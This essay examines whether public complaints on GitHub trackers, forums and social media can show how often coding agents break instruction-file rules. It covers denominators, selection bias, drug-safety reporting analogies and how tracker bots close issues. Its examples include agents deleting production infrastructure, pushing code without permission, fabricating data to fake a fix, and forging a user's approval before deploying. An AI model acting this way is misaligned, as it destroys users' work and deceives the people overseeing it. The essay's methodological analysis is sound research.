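# Public issue trackers and forums as evidence on how often coding agents ignore rules

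## Instruction files and the places where users report broken rules

A coding agent is a language model that works inside a developer's software project. A program called the harness lets the model read and edit files, run commands and see the results, and the model continues until it judges the task complete. The harness supplies the model's prompts and tools, and determines what text it sees and what it is permitted to do. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and the code editor Cursor are three widely used harnesses. Cursor offers models from several companies, so a developer can change the model and keep the same harness.

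An agent starts each session with no memory of the project's conventions, so developers write an instruction file, a text file of standing project rules that the harness puts into the model's context (the text the model receives before it answers). The file is CLAUDE.md in Claude Code and AGENTS.md in Codex and many other tools, while Cursor has its own format. Agents sometimes break these rules, and some of the developers who notice complain in public. The complaints are easy to find and count, and people cite them to argue that agents ignore rules all the time, that the problem is getting worse, or that one product is to blame. How well the complaints support these claims depends partly on what an instruction file does and what a complaint records.

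### How a rule reaches the model

A short instruction file might look like this:

```
# Project rules
- Use 2-space indentation.
- Run `npm test` before committing.
- Never modify generated files in `dist/` or `build/`.
- Ask before adding a new production dependency.
```

The first line is a style rule, the second is a process rule, the third tells the agent not to touch generated files, and the fourth, on dependencies, requires it to stop and ask. The first two follow samples in Anthropic's documentation, the third follows one in Cursor's *Rules*, and the fourth follows one in OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md*.

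When a session starts, Claude Code combines the CLAUDE.md files from the working directory and every directory above it. The model receives the combined text as a user message, after the system prompt (the vendor's own instructions). Codex starts with the developer's personal AGENTS.md, then adds the project's files from the root folder down to the current one, stopping at 32 KiB unless the developer raises the limit. Cursor puts rule text at the start of the model's context. A developer can have a rule included every time, only for certain files, only when the agent judges it relevant from a short description, or only when the developer calls it by name.

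Nothing in this process compares the agent's work with the rules. Anthropic describes CLAUDE.md as "context, not enforced configuration" and adds that there is "no guarantee of strict compliance", especially where instructions are vague or contradict each other. The model usually tries to follow the file but may fail. For anything that must hold every time, Anthropic points developers to permission settings, which the harness applies whatever the model decides, and hooks, which are commands that the harness runs at fixed moments such as before a commit. Codex has the same division. Duke University's *Introduction and Control Model* (2026), a guide for the university's Codex users, separates the "hard runtime controls" in a configuration file from AGENTS.md, which it classes as natural-language instructions. The hard controls also have gaps, according to Duke, whose staff found as of April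 2026 that Codex could read almost any file on a computer regardless of the configuration.

Similar complaints can therefore describe different faults. If an agent gets past a permission setting, the harness has a defect. If it modifies a file in `dist/` despite the third line above, the model has done what the vendor warned it might do. Only the second is a rule violation in the sense used here, meaning an agent action that breaks an explicit rule that was in force and applied to the case. A rule is not in force if, for example, its file failed to load.

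The harness may also weaken the instructions it passes to the model. According to tianpan.co's *Your CLAUDE.md Is Probably Too Long (And That's Why It's Not Working)* (2026), a developer's blog post, Claude Code adds a reminder that the file's content "may or may not be relevant" and that the model should not respond to it unless it is highly relevant to the task. If that is accurate, the model is probably more likely to ignore rules that apply only occasionally. However, this is one blogger's account, and Anthropic attributes uneven compliance to files that are too long, vague or inconsistent.

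Anthropic suggests adding an instruction when Claude makes the same mistake a second time, and Cursor tells users to add rules only after they see the agent repeat an error. This advice affects counts of violations, because a developer who follows it ends up with a file full of things the model tends to get wrong. The agent will then break written rules more often than the unwritten conventions it follows without a reminder, and nobody posts about those conventions.

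### How common the files are and what they contain

Zarzycki (2026), in *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, took a census of instruction files in 22,854 public GitHub repositories. The repositories span thirteen programming languages, and each had at least 1,000 stars and changes in the 90 days before October 16, 2026. Of these, 6,006 (26.3%) had an AGENTS.md or a CLAUDE.md in the root folder. The share was 23.2% among the least-starred projects and 59.6% among the 89 most-starred ones. By language, it ranged from 13.0% for C to 40.8% for TypeScript. Only 1.5% of the repositories had Cursor's own rule folder.

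When a project had both files, CLAUDE.md usually just pointed to AGENTS.md, so several tools could use the same rules. Claude Code itself began reading AGENTS.md on September 18, 2026, but by default only in projects without a CLAUDE.md.

The median set of instructions was 818 words long, and one in ten exceeded 3,000. Nearly all sets (98.2%) contained at least one rule. On average, rules made up about half of the statements, and the rest were descriptions of the project and references such as lists of commands. The most common subjects were code conventions (74.4% of repositories had a rule on them), building and delivering the software (72.6%) and the agent's own way of working (67.3%). About half of the sets told the agent to verify its work before declaring it done. Prohibitions, which tend to prompt angry posts when broken, appeared in 77.8% of the sets but made up only 15.8% of the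 average set's rules. Most rules (74.0%) came without a reason.

Language models did the labelling behind these figures, and when Zarzycki coded 60 statements by hand, the models chose the same subject area in only 43 to 50% of cases. They agreed with Zarzycki on whether a statement was a rule or a description in 82 to 83% of cases, so the count of rules is more reliable than the ranking of topics. The census also leaves out private company code, where a great deal of agent work presumably happens, and it records which files exist but not whether an agent ever worked under them.

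Zarzycki's 341,852 statements came from 6,577 files, an average of about 52 per file, of which about 27 are rules. Long files raise that average, but an ordinary session in such a project still gives the model a couple of dozen rules at once, and several of them may apply each time it edits a file.

### Where users report broken rules

**The GitHub trackers of Claude Code and Codex.** Anthropic and OpenAI each keep a public repository for their agent on GitHub, the largest code-sharing site, and each repository has an issue tracker. Anyone with a free GitHub account can open an issue. Every issue needs a title, and a repository's owners can add a form with other required fields, such as the version number or the steps to reproduce the fault. The vendor's staff and bots label and close issues. Anyone can see an issue's text, labels, status (open or closed), replies and emoji reactions without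 an account. A thumbs-up reaction works as a vote.

A good issue can record the rule, what the agent did and how many tokens it used. In *Model ignores CLAUDE.md instructions despite reading them at session start*, chrispicht reported that Claude Code had broken two rules in one session, and quoted one that forbade it to launch several agents in parallel without permission. It had started three at once. The user rejected two of them, but all three were already running, and together they used about 27,000 tokens (the word fragments vendors use to measure usage). The issue's number, 27032, doesn't show how many such complaints exist, because GitHub numbers all issues and proposed code changes in a repository in one sequence.

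Codex users also report problems on OpenAI's community forum. In the thread *Codex not processing root level Agent.md*, one user complained that Codex was ignoring the project's instructions, and another replied that the file should be named AGENTS.md.

Cursor runs a forum, moderated by its staff, where registered users report bugs, request features and talk with one another and with staff. Bug reports follow a template. *Strongly misaligned priorities in Claude make it violate rules* has headings for where the bug appears, a description, steps to reproduce it, the expected behaviour, the operating system, the exact version of Cursor (here a build of August 13, 2025) and whether the bug stops the user from working. The developer who filed it had several rules against running any project-wide formatting or lint fix, a command that corrects small style errors automatically. The agent ran one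 anyway and changed hundreds of files. The report has no heading for the text of the rule or for the number of times the agent had followed it.

Forum readers see replies, likes and view counts. One reply in this thread acknowledged the problem and advised shorter chats and fewer active rules. The forum software closed the thread 22 days after the last reply, so a later reader with the same complaint would have had to start a new thread.

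Several Reddit communities discuss coding agents, including r/ClaudeAI, r/ClaudeCode, r/cursor and r/codex. Anyone with an account can post, though a community may reject posts from very new accounts. A post needs little more than a title, and users don't have to name a version or show the rule that was broken. Most complaints are a paragraph of text or a screenshot. Volunteer moderators write each community's rules, remove posts and sometimes direct all complaints about a product into one standing thread. Readers see a post's comments and its score, which is upvotes minus downvotes, and popular posts appear first by default.

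**X.** Anyone with an account on X can post a complaint, though accounts that do not pay are limited to 280 characters. That leaves room for an accusation and perhaps a screenshot, but seldom for the rule, the version and the sequence of events. The company enforces general rules on conduct, and users can attach corrective notes to misleading posts, but nobody moderates for accuracy or relevance as a forum's staff might. The visible counts of likes, reposts, replies and views reflect the size of the author's following as well as interest in the complaint.

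**Hacker News** is a link-sharing site run by the start-up investor Y Combinator and read by programmers. Registered users submit a title with either a link or text, so complaints about agents are often second-hand, posted as links to blog posts or GitHub issues, and most first-hand stories are in the comments. A small paid staff moderates the site, and users can flag submissions. Readers can see a submission's points and number of comments, but not the points of individual comments, so they cannot tell how many people agreed with a story told in a comment.

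A GitHub issue or a report on Cursor's forum can link a violation to a product version and a date, the minimum needed for a comparison over time. Reddit, X and Hacker News have reports from more people but with less detail. None of these sources has a record of the sessions in which the agent followed its instructions.

### Three questions and the missing denominator

People read these reports to find out how often agents break rules, whether they break them more often than before, and which model or tool is worst. In the lint complaint on Cursor's forum, the developer addressed all three, writing that the rules were "constantly being violated", that Claude normally followed them but "lately" did not, and, in the title, that Claude was at fault.

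To turn "constantly" into a violation rate, one must divide the number of violations by a denominator, the number of times the rule applied. Here, that is the number of times the agent met lint errors with the rule in its context. If, to use invented figures, the agent met such errors 200 times in a month and ran the forbidden command four times, the rate would be only 2%, though that is still infuriating when each violation rewrites hundreds of files.

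Checking the claim behind "lately" requires a denominator for each period. If the developer used the agent more the next month, and it met lint errors 500 times and ran the command eight times, the violations would have doubled while the rate fell to 1.6%. As for the title, the same developer wrote in a follow-up that Claude just happened to be the model in use and that GPT-5 and Grok Code had "similar issues". If another model had met the errors only 20 times and broken the rule once, it would have caused one complaint to Claude's four but had a higher rate, 5%, although one failure in 20 tries is weak evidence.

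The denominator also depends on what one counts as an occasion. For the rule on running tests before committing, each commit is an occasion. For the rule on generated files, one could count every edit the agent makes, or only the tasks where changing a generated file would have been a shortcut. Counting only those tasks gives a much higher rate from the same violations, so two sound studies of one rule can report very different rates.

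Public reports add one more unknown, the reporting rate, or the share of violations that end up as public reports. For any one kind of rule over any one period, leaving aside duplicate and mistaken reports,

reports = reporting rate × violation rate × denominator.

Trackers and forums show only how many violations users report. If reports double, agents may have become worse at following rules, users may have become readier to complain, or agents may be doing more work to which rules apply. The amount of such work, at least, has certainly grown. By Zarzycki's dating of the files that survive, about 1,300 of the popular repositories in the census had an instruction file at the end of 2025, and about 6,000 had one by mid-October 2026. If nothing else had changed, an agent that broke rules at the same rate per occasion would have given its users more than four times as many violations to report.

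## Which broken rules get reported

Some violations are far more likely than others to be reported publicly, so the violations that appear on trackers differ systematically from those that occurred. This is called selection bias. Without it, a low reporting rate would not matter much. If a tracker picked up one violation in a thousand at random, the mix would be about right, and anyone who knew the fraction could estimate the total.

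For a post to appear, a rule has to apply, the agent has to break it, and the user has to notice, blame the agent and take the trouble to write. A violation goes unreported if any of the user's three steps fails, and some kinds go unreported much more often than others.

### From a broken rule to a post

Whether a user notices a violation depends a good deal on the rule, as the four sample rules on indentation, tests, generated files and dependencies show. If the agent skips the tests and commits code that happens to work, the user learns of the violation only by reading the list of commands the agent ran. If the agent edits a generated file, the next build may overwrite the edit, so the user notices that the fix did not last but not that the agent broke a rule. Wrong indentation is easy to see, but many projects run a formatter that corrects it before anyone looks. A new dependency adds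 a line to the project's list of packages, but a developer who accepts changes without reading them may find it weeks later and not know which session added it.

Users who approve every edit will catch more violations than users who leave an agent to run a long task unattended. Two tools with the same violation rate can therefore differ in how many violations their users see, if those users work differently.

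Users probably never report most of the small violations they notice. They undo the change, perhaps type a correction, and carry on. Even session logs lack some of these cases, because developers often work around a fault without mentioning it to the agent. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) acknowledge this gap in their own analysis of 20,574 sessions, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*.

A user who notices a violation may also blame the instructions instead of the agent, perhaps because the rule was vague or the file had grown too long. The user then rewrites the rule, which is close to what Anthropic recommends after a repeated mistake, so the violation leads to an edit in CLAUDE.md but no public report. Other users wrongly blame the agent. In the thread on OpenAI's forum about Codex ignoring a project's instructions, the instruction file apparently had the wrong name, so the complaint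 did not reflect a violation.

A complaint also counts against whichever product the user blames. Sorting the threads on Cursor's forum by title would count the lint complaint against Claude alone, although the user who posted it had similar trouble with other models.

The last step is writing the post. A GitHub issue with a version number, the text of the rule and the steps to reproduce the fault can take half an hour to write, and the author gets nothing in return except perhaps a fix. Developers who work on private company code often can't post the evidence, because a screenshot of the session may show the code.

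The best description of who reports such incidents comes from a project that collects these posts. For *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs searched X for screenshots and shared chats in which AI systems appeared to act against their users' wishes or to conceal what they were doing. They found 698 separate incidents between October 2025 and March 2026, many of them involving coding agents. They expect their collection to favour behaviour dramatic enough to make somebody post, and users who have an X account, are free of confidentiality constraints and have the technical knowledge to see that the behaviour matters. Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026), a news report on the monitoring project that grew out of this work, adds that software developers posted most of the cases recorded this year. The project's staff believe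 their totals are too low because they can record an incident only after someone has noticed it, recognised it as significant and reported it in public.

### What the posts have too much of

If small violations go unreported, serious ones must make up a larger share of the reports. For a rough comparison, Tang and colleagues found 16,118 episodes in their logs in which a developer corrected or objected to the agent, and 11 of those, about one in 1,500, involved hard-to-reverse damage to a system. At that rate, the 698 incidents in the X collection would be expected to include at most one such case, but they include several. In one, Claude Code ran a command that deleted a company's entire production infrastructure, including a database with two and a half years of student submissions. In another, Google's coding tool Antigravity misread an instruction to clear a cache and wiped a user's whole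 D: drive.

This comparison is loose. The logs come from developers who chose to publish their sessions, and many of the 16,118 episodes are misunderstandings that broke no explicit rule. Shaffer Shane and colleagues also filtered the posts that users wrote. They searched for posts that mentioned AI, contained an image or a link to a shared chat, and included either a word connected with deception or disobedience or a word expressing a reaction such as shock, surprise or fear. A language model kept 183,420 of the 3,391,950 results as possibly relevant. A stronger model then scored each of these from 0 to 9, with instructions to choose the lower score when in doubt, and only the 895 posts that scored at least 5 were kept. A complaint that an agent used tabs where the file asked for spaces would have had almost no chance of being included, however many people made it.

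Even so, Shaffer Shane and colleagues judged most of the harm in their collection to be limited, minor or easy to undo, so serious harm can't be the only reason people report violations. Surprise and comedy also seem to prompt reports. In one incident, an agent repeatedly claimed to have fixed a fault in a dashboard, then made up data to show that the fix worked, and explained to the user that it did this "so you'd stop being angry".

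A rule in capitals probably has the same advantage. When a file contains "NEVER push to main" and the next screenshot shows the agent pushing to main, readers need no explanation and the person posting has no reason to wonder whether the rule was clear enough. Showing that an agent broke "prefer small functions where practical" would take a paragraph of argument, and most people wouldn't bother. Prohibitions were only a small part of the average set of rules in Zarzycki's census, so if they made up half of a collection of complaints, that would be better evidence of what people find worth posting than of which rules agents break.

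Similarly, shoppers who loved or hated a purchase are more likely to review it than those who found it adequate, so star ratings tend to cluster at both extremes. Reports about coding agents cluster only at the negative extreme, because hardly anyone opens a GitHub issue to record that an agent ran the tests as instructed.

### A formula for the number of reports

These steps split the reporting rate into two factors, the chance d that the user notices a violation and the chance p that a user who has noticed it blames the agent and posts. If S is the number of sessions in which a given rule applied and r the violation rate per session, the expected number of reports N is

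N = S × r × d × p.

The formula counts at most one violation per session.

In an invented example, a rule applies in 1,000,000 sessions of Tool A and 4,000,000 sessions of Tool B. Tool A's agent breaks the rule in 2% of those sessions, and Tool B's agent breaks it in 1%. Users of both tools notice half of the violations and publicly report one in a thousand of those they notice.

| Invented figures | Tool A | Tool B |
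|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the rule applied (S) | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Violation rate (r) | 2% | 1% |
| Violations (S × r) | 20,000 | 40,000 |
| Violations users notice (d = 0.5) | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| Public reports (p = 0.001) | 10 | 20 |

Tool B gets twice as many reports even though its agent breaks the rule half as often. A reader who sees only the last row would pick the wrong tool, and reading the individual reports wouldn't reveal the mistake, since they could all be accurate.

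Vendors could help by publishing their session numbers, but that would not settle the violation rate. With S known, the reader still has to divide by d and p, which are guesses. Suppose that Tool A's vendor confirms the million sessions, and that sensible guesses range from 0.3 to 0.8 for d and from 0.0003 to 0.003 for p. Ten reports are then compatible with a violation rate anywhere from 0.4% to 11%.

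Comparisons between tools have the same weakness. If d and p are the same for both tools, they cancel out, and the reader can correctly conclude that A's violation rate is twice B's. But if A's users are twice as likely to post, perhaps because A is popular with people who spend their day on X, then the same 10 and 20 reports would come from two tools with the same 1% violation rate. A difference that large in posting habits seems quite plausible, and readers couldn't detect it from the reports.

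The example also treats all violations alike. Suppose that 1% of Tool A's 20,000 violations, or 200, destroy somebody's work. Every victim notices, and one in fifty posts a report, which makes 4. Users notice half of the other 19,800, and six in ten thousand of those who notice post a report, which adds about 6. The total is still about 10, but 40% of the reports now describe destroyed work, compared with 1% of the violations. A reader who took the reports as typical would overestimate the share of violations that destroy work by a factor of 40, and could not tell from the reports that there were 20,000 violations.

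### What drug regulators say about their own reports

Drug regulators have faced this problem for decades. The United Kingdom's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, through which patients and doctors report suspected side effects. The scheme has collected more than 1.3 million reports since 1963. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been handling about 6 million reports a year on medicines, devices, food and other products, and in 2026 it began to merge its databases into one, the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). Shaffer Shane and colleagues compare their method to the Yellow Card scheme, arguing that a body of reports can be useful even if nobody can verify each one.

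Both agencies warn against treating these numbers as frequencies. The FDA tells users of its dashboard that the reports give no basis for estimating how often an event occurs. The Association of Immunization Managers' *The FDA's New Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS) Database* quotes a broader disclaimer that visitors must accept before they see the data. The disclaimer states that the data alone cannot establish event rates, show whether rates are changing, or compare the rates of different products. People try to use complaints about coding agents for the same three purposes.

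The agencies' reasons fit the formula well. On S, the MHRA explains that it has limited information about how many people took a medicine without a reaction. openFDA's *Drug Adverse Event Overview*, a guide to the American data, adds that popular products collect more reports simply because more people use them, as with Tool B. The MHRA raised this in a reply carried by Bro Radio's *Hundreds of deaths suspected of being linked to weight loss jabs reported*, which asked readers to set the reports against the millions of prescriptions for these drugs in the UK.

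MHRA's *Freedom of Information request on information regarding the population of the UK* (2021) lists factors that affect d and p for drug reactions, and the list would need few changes to apply to software. Reporting varies with how serious a reaction is, how easy it is to recognise, how widely people use the drug, and how much publicity the drug gets. It tends to be highest in a medicine's first year or two on the market and to fall afterwards. If users of coding agents behave similarly, a newly launched model will attract more complaints per violation than one people are used to.

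For two Covid-19 booster vaccines, the MHRA knew the number of occasions, which was the number of doses given. Its *Coronavirus vaccine summary of Yellow Card reporting* gives about 0.5 reports per 1,000 doses. The agency calls this a reporting rate, because it is still the product of the other three factors. The rate of side effects was surely higher, since sore arms alone are more common than that.

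Estimates of the shortfall are crude. Based on various surveys, the Committee on Safety of Medicines, a former UK advisory body, estimated that only 10 to 15% of serious reactions get reported. The figure is old, and regulators do not treat it as a fixed multiplier for estimating the true total. In a written answer of March 26, 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Heart Diseases* (2026), the health minister Zubir Ahmed said that reporting rates vary greatly with the condition, the product, public interest and media attention. The MHRA therefore holds no estimate of under-reporting for the two heart conditions he had been asked about.

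The reporting rate for broken rules is probably well below 10%, although no survey of developers seems to have measured it. A serious drug reaction often brings the patient to a doctor, who can file the report, and the MHRA has built its form into the software of almost all UK general practices. A developer whose agent ran the wrong lint command has to file the report alone, about an event that injured no one. Reporting may be easier for developers in one respect, because they can copy the exact words from the session on their screen, whereas a patient has to guess whether a headache came from the pill.

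Regulators still collect reports despite this because reports are good at revealing harms that nobody knew to look for. Clinical trials involve thousands of people, and rare reactions may only appear when millions use the product. MHRA's *Guidance on adverse drug reactions* defines a signal as reported information on a possible causal link, previously unknown or poorly documented, between a drug and an event. A signal usually takes more than one report, but the agency assesses every report on new medicines under additional monitoring, since one case may be important. It then looks for confirmation elsewhere, such as in epidemiological studies and patient records, before it treats the reaction as real.

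The MHRA also uses a method of finding signals that requires no denominator. Each week it computes a score for every combination of drug and reaction, which shows whether people report that combination unusually often compared with the rest of the database. In a simple version for coding agents, again with invented figures, 60 of 400 complaints about one agent (15%) concern code pushed to a shared repository without permission, compared with 60 of 2,000 complaints about all other agents (3%). The first agent's share is five times as high, so somebody should look into its pushes.

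This method removes some of the unknowns. If the first agent had twice as many users, or users who were twice as likely to complain about everything, it would have 800 complaints, 120 of them about pushes, and the share would still be 15%. But the score does not measure how often the agent pushes without permission. The share would also be high if the agent did so no more often than its rivals but broke other rules less. And it would rise sharply if one story about an unauthorised push went viral and prompted others to post theirs.

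### What a count does establish

A count of reports sets a lower limit on the number of violations. If ten authentic reports describe ten different violations, at least ten happened, whatever the values of d and p. This is the one numerical conclusion that needs no guess about users' behaviour, but it is weak. For Tool A in the invented example, ten reports in a million sessions show only that the violation rate was at least 0.001%, and the true rate was 2,000 times higher.

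The lower limit also depends on the reports being separate, genuine and about rule violations by coding agents. In the X collection, 197 of the 895 posts that passed the scoring repeated an incident already in the set, leaving Shaffer Shane and colleagues with 698. They say their merging may have missed some duplicates and combined some distinct incidents. The FDA has the same problem when a patient and a manufacturer both report one event. The scoring is another source of error. On a sample of 52 posts, two human experts reached an agreement of 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect, and the model that did the scoring reached 0.77 against the humans' consensus, so some incidents near the threshold could have been scored on either side of it. The 698 also include made-up results and other conduct that broke no explicit rule, and some involve chatbots rather than coding agents, so a lower limit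 on rule violations by coding agents would be below 698 by an unknown amount.

Reports also establish that a behaviour exists. Shaffer Shane and colleagues call their best cases proofs of existence, meaning that at least some models do this in some circumstances outside a laboratory. Selection bias does no harm for that purpose, because a single sound case is enough. In one of their incidents, Google's Gemini reportedly pushed code straight to a production repository although its instructions prohibited pushing without the user's permission. If the post is authentic, such a prohibition does not always hold, even if the agent obeyed it in every other session that month.

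Such reports can also suggest tests. In another of the incidents, Claude wrote a message approving a deployment as if the user had sent it, then deployed the site. When the user objected, Claude claimed that the approval had come from the user. A natural test for this rule would check whether an approval came before each deployment, and this session would have passed. The tester would also have to check who wrote the approval, which is not an obvious check until someone has posted a case like this one.

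## How issue trackers sort, merge and close reports

After a user posts a complaint on GitHub, the vendor's bots and staff label it, look for similar reports and often close it. This suits vendors, who run trackers to find faults they can fix, but it changes what a later search turns up. Staff receive too many reports to read them all closely. According to gentic.news' *How to Get Your Claude Code Issues Noticed* (2026), the Claude Code tracker received 2,000 to 2,500 new issues a week in March 2026 and had about 6,000 open, and bots made 49 to 71% of all closures. These figures are rough because the article is an AI-generated summary of someone else's analysis.

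### An issue in the Claude Code tracker

Suppose a developer's CLAUDE.md forbids changes to `dist/`, as in the sample file, and Claude Code edits a file there anyway. The developer opens an issue. This triggers a workflow, a script that GitHub runs automatically in response to events in a repository, which has a Claude model read the issue and attach labels such as `bug`, `needs-info` or `needs-repro`.

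A script closes issues with certain labels if nobody answers in time. Anthropic allows three days for issues that don't seem to be about Claude Code, and seven days for issues that need more information or steps to reproduce the fault. Until around February 2026, authors saw only the new label and, some days later, a closing comment. Anthropic then added an automatic comment that explains what is missing and how long the author has to reply.

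Trackers ask for steps to reproduce a fault, and these are harder to give for a broken rule than for most faults. A crash that happens every time on a certain operating system is easy to demonstrate. An agent that occasionally breaks a rule against editing `dist/` may follow it when the developer tries the same prompt again, and the violation may depend on an hour of earlier conversation. Trackers therefore probably lose reports of occasional violations faster than reports of constant ones.

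The next step is duplicate detection, which Anthropic removed at some point and restored around October 2025. *Find likely duplicate GitHub issues through parallel search and evidence filtering* describes the command, which has Claude summarise the new issue, run several searches at once, discard poor matches and post links to possible duplicates in a comment. In the version that ran in early 2026, another script closed the issue three days after that comment unless the author objected with a thumbs-down.

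Merging duplicates makes sense for an ordinary bug, because fifty reports of the same crash describe one fault, and one open issue is enough to get it fixed. Fifty reports of rule violations, however, describe fifty separate events, in different projects and often under different rules. An issue about `dist/` and an issue about skipped tests might both be closed as duplicates of an older one with a title like "Claude ignores CLAUDE.md". The text of the closed issues stays on GitHub, but anyone who counts only the older issue will get a much lower minimum number of violations than the separate reports would have given.

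In early 2026, a script marked issues that were still open as stale after 14 days without activity and closed them 14 days later. Another script locked closed issues after a week, so developers who later had the same problem could not comment and had to open a new issue.

The maintainers of Next.js, a widely used framework for building websites, waited much longer before marking an issue stale, at first two years and later 18 months. They still concluded that inactivity was a poor sign of whether an issue was relevant, since an old issue may be fixed or may be a real bug that nobody has revisited. Next.js' *How we closed 1500 GitHub issues* describes how the maintainers used an AI agent to research the backlog and cut their open issues from 2,244 on August 10, 2026 to 995 on September 4. Most of that drop came from cleaning up the list, though a chart of open issues over those weeks would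 make the software appear to have improved dramatically.

Anthropic's script closed some issues even though users had replied to the warning, because it went by the date of the label and ignored later comments. Anthropic corrected this around February 2026. In the same change, it stopped the script from marking issues with ten or more thumbs-up reactions as stale or closing them for inactivity. This protection had previously covered only feature requests, so equally popular complaints about broken rules could expire. Since the change, complaints with at least ten votes have stayed on the open list while less popular ones have dropped off it, whether or not the underlying problem was fixed.

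If a bot closes an issue as a duplicate of an older one, and the older one later expires, no open issue about the problem remains even though nobody has fixed it. GitHub's issue list shows only open issues by default, so a casual visitor would find no report of it.

### The Codex tracker and Cursor's forum

Since at least early November 2025, OpenAI has also had a model label every new Codex issue. The instructions, in OpenAI's *Issue Labeler*, require the model to apply exactly one of the labels `bug`, `enhancement` and `documentation`, with `bug` as the default when it is unsure. They define a bug as a reproducible defect. The model may add other labels from a list of fifteen, and the closest match for a broken rule is `model-behavior`, which covers forgotten goals, refusals to work, invented details about the user's computer, wrong statements about usage limits and other anomalies. There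 is no label for an ignored AGENTS.md. A count of `model-behavior` issues would therefore include unrelated problems, and it may also miss rule violations that the model filed under `context-management`, the label for problems with long sessions.

The labels have also changed over time. On November 6, 2025, OpenAI's Eric Traut updated the labelling model's instructions, explaining that he had been refining the labels while working through the backlog and the old instructions were out of date. OpenAI added more labels in February 2026. The labeller runs when somebody opens an issue or requests a new run by adding a special label, so older issues may still carry labels from an earlier scheme. A rise in `model-behavior` issues after one of these updates could be partly due to the update.

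Codex had a duplicate detector by January 3, 2026, when a contributor's change listed it among the workflows running needlessly on copies of the repository. Like the labeller, it ran on every new issue. The list also includes a daily job that closes inactive code contributions but none that closes inactive issues, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that OpenAI was not closing Codex issues for inactivity at the time. If so, an old complaint with no replies would have stayed open in the Codex tracker long after an equivalent one had been closed in Claude Code's, and comparing open issues would make Codex look worse for that reason alone.

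Cursor's reports are threads in a company forum, where a closed thread, like the lint complaint, stops accepting replies but still appears in search results alongside newer ones. Closing reports therefore affects a keyword search there less than it affects GitHub's default list, though the search probably returns more repeats, since later complaints go into new threads. Forum staff can also remove or rearrange threads, and an outsider can't easily tell how often they do.

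### What researchers found in closed bug reports

Two groups of researchers have mined the trackers systematically, and both had to decide which issues to leave out.

In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) classified 3,864 bug reports from Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI by hand. They read each report's description and discussion and recorded the bug's type, root cause, symptom and location in the tool. The most common symptoms were failed communication with the vendor's servers (18.3%), problems with the terminal display or keyboard input (14.0%) and commands that did not run properly (12.7%). They conclude that most bugs come from the engineering around the model, such as integration and configuration, and not from the model's reasoning.

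That conclusion depends heavily on how they filtered the issues. They started with 26,675 issues and kept only the 6,051 that had a bug label and were closed by December 12, 2025. They then removed by hand duplicates, test issues, reports about abandoned features, and reports that did not describe a real defect, such as those caused by user error. This left about 14% of the original issues.

A complaint about an ignored rule can be missing from a study's sample because the issue is still open, it has a different label, a bot marked it as a duplicate, or the researchers decided it was not a defect. Zhang and colleagues write that a model's misunderstanding of instructions "could not essentially be a bug", because it only reflects the instability of the model's predictions. They make an exception for tools that consistently misread an instruction. They also say that users rarely report such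 errors, but this is hard to judge from their sample because their filter tends to remove those reports.

Zhang and colleagues still attributed 145 of the bugs that passed the filter, or 3.8%, to the model's failure to follow explicit instructions. These belong to a larger category of faults in the model's behaviour, which accounts for 385 bugs (10.0%). Sorted by symptom, 38 bugs (1.0%) involved changes that went beyond what the user had asked for. The 3.8% is best read as the share of closed, accepted, non-duplicate bug reports that concerned ignored instructions, and the share among all complaints may well be higher. The researchers removed 2,187 issues by hand but give no breakdown by reason, so the paper does not show how many of those were about the model.

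The filter also affected the three tools differently. Closed issues with a bug label made up 49% of all issues for Codex, 24% for Claude Code and only 8% for Gemini CLI. OpenAI's instruction to choose `bug` when in doubt may partly explain the high Codex figure. Faults in the model's behaviour made up 15.4% of the Codex sample and 6.8% of the Claude Code sample, but a difference in labelling could produce this gap even if Codex doesn't behave worse.

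### Ignored instructions among agent-reactive bugs

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, looked for a narrower kind of fault, which appears only when the model gives a particular response and the harness handles it badly. In one Codex issue, a main agent started a sub-agent and gave it a copy of the conversation so far, followed by a message telling it to work only on its own task. The sub-agent's model ignored the message, mistook itself for the main agent and started sub-agents of its own, which the harness allowed. Examining the model or the harness code alone would not have revealed the problem.

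Chen and colleagues collected every issue up to April 2026 from Codex, Gemini CLI, and two toolkits for building agents, LangChain and CrewAI. They did not include Claude Code. They used keywords to discard anything that was not a bug report, then dropped bugs whose steps to reproduce never reached the model. Of the rest, they kept only issues with enough discussion to analyse, which for Codex and Gemini CLI meant a linked code change or comments from at least three people other than the author. Two of the researchers reviewed the remaining 3,037 issues and identified 255 agent-reactive bugs.

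Ignored instructions are the largest of the eight categories of model behaviour that trigger these bugs, accounting for 67 of the 255 issues (26%) and 36 of the 82 Codex issues (44%). The category is broader than rule violations. It includes any case where the model disregards the user's request or the harness's own prompts, such as the sub-agent above, or a model that answered "Not relevant (NO)" when asked for YES or NO. Chen and colleagues do not report how many of the 67 involved an instruction file.

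The 44% figure is also easy to misread, since it depends on everything that the researchers removed first. The 36 Codex issues make up very different shares of the tracker at different stages of the filter:

| Codex issues up to April 2026 | Number | The 36 issues as a share |
|---|---|---|
| All issues | 8,523 | 0.4% |
| Bug reports | 6,290 | 0.6% |
| Bug reports whose steps reach the model | 2,428 | 1.5% |
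| The same, with enough discussion | 963 | 3.7% |
| Agent-reactive bugs | 82 | 44% |

The problem looks smallest in the top row and largest in the bottom one. The 3.7% is the fairest share, because the researchers examined all 963 issues it is based on. The shares in the rows above it are too low by an unknown amount, because the researchers probably discarded some issues that also described ignored instructions. They would usually have discarded a short complaint with no steps to reproduce, or one that fewer than three other people commented on, before anyone read it. The 3.7% is close to the 3.8% that Zhang and colleagues found across their three tools, but the two samples differ so much that the match could be a coincidence.

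Chen and colleagues also found that 54 of the 67 issues (81%) were silent errors, in which the agent produced a fluent, plausible result and neither the user nor the harness received a warning. Users had to compare the result with the tool log or the changed files to see that something was wrong. This supports the guess that many violations go unnoticed, though somebody must have noticed these 54 to report them.

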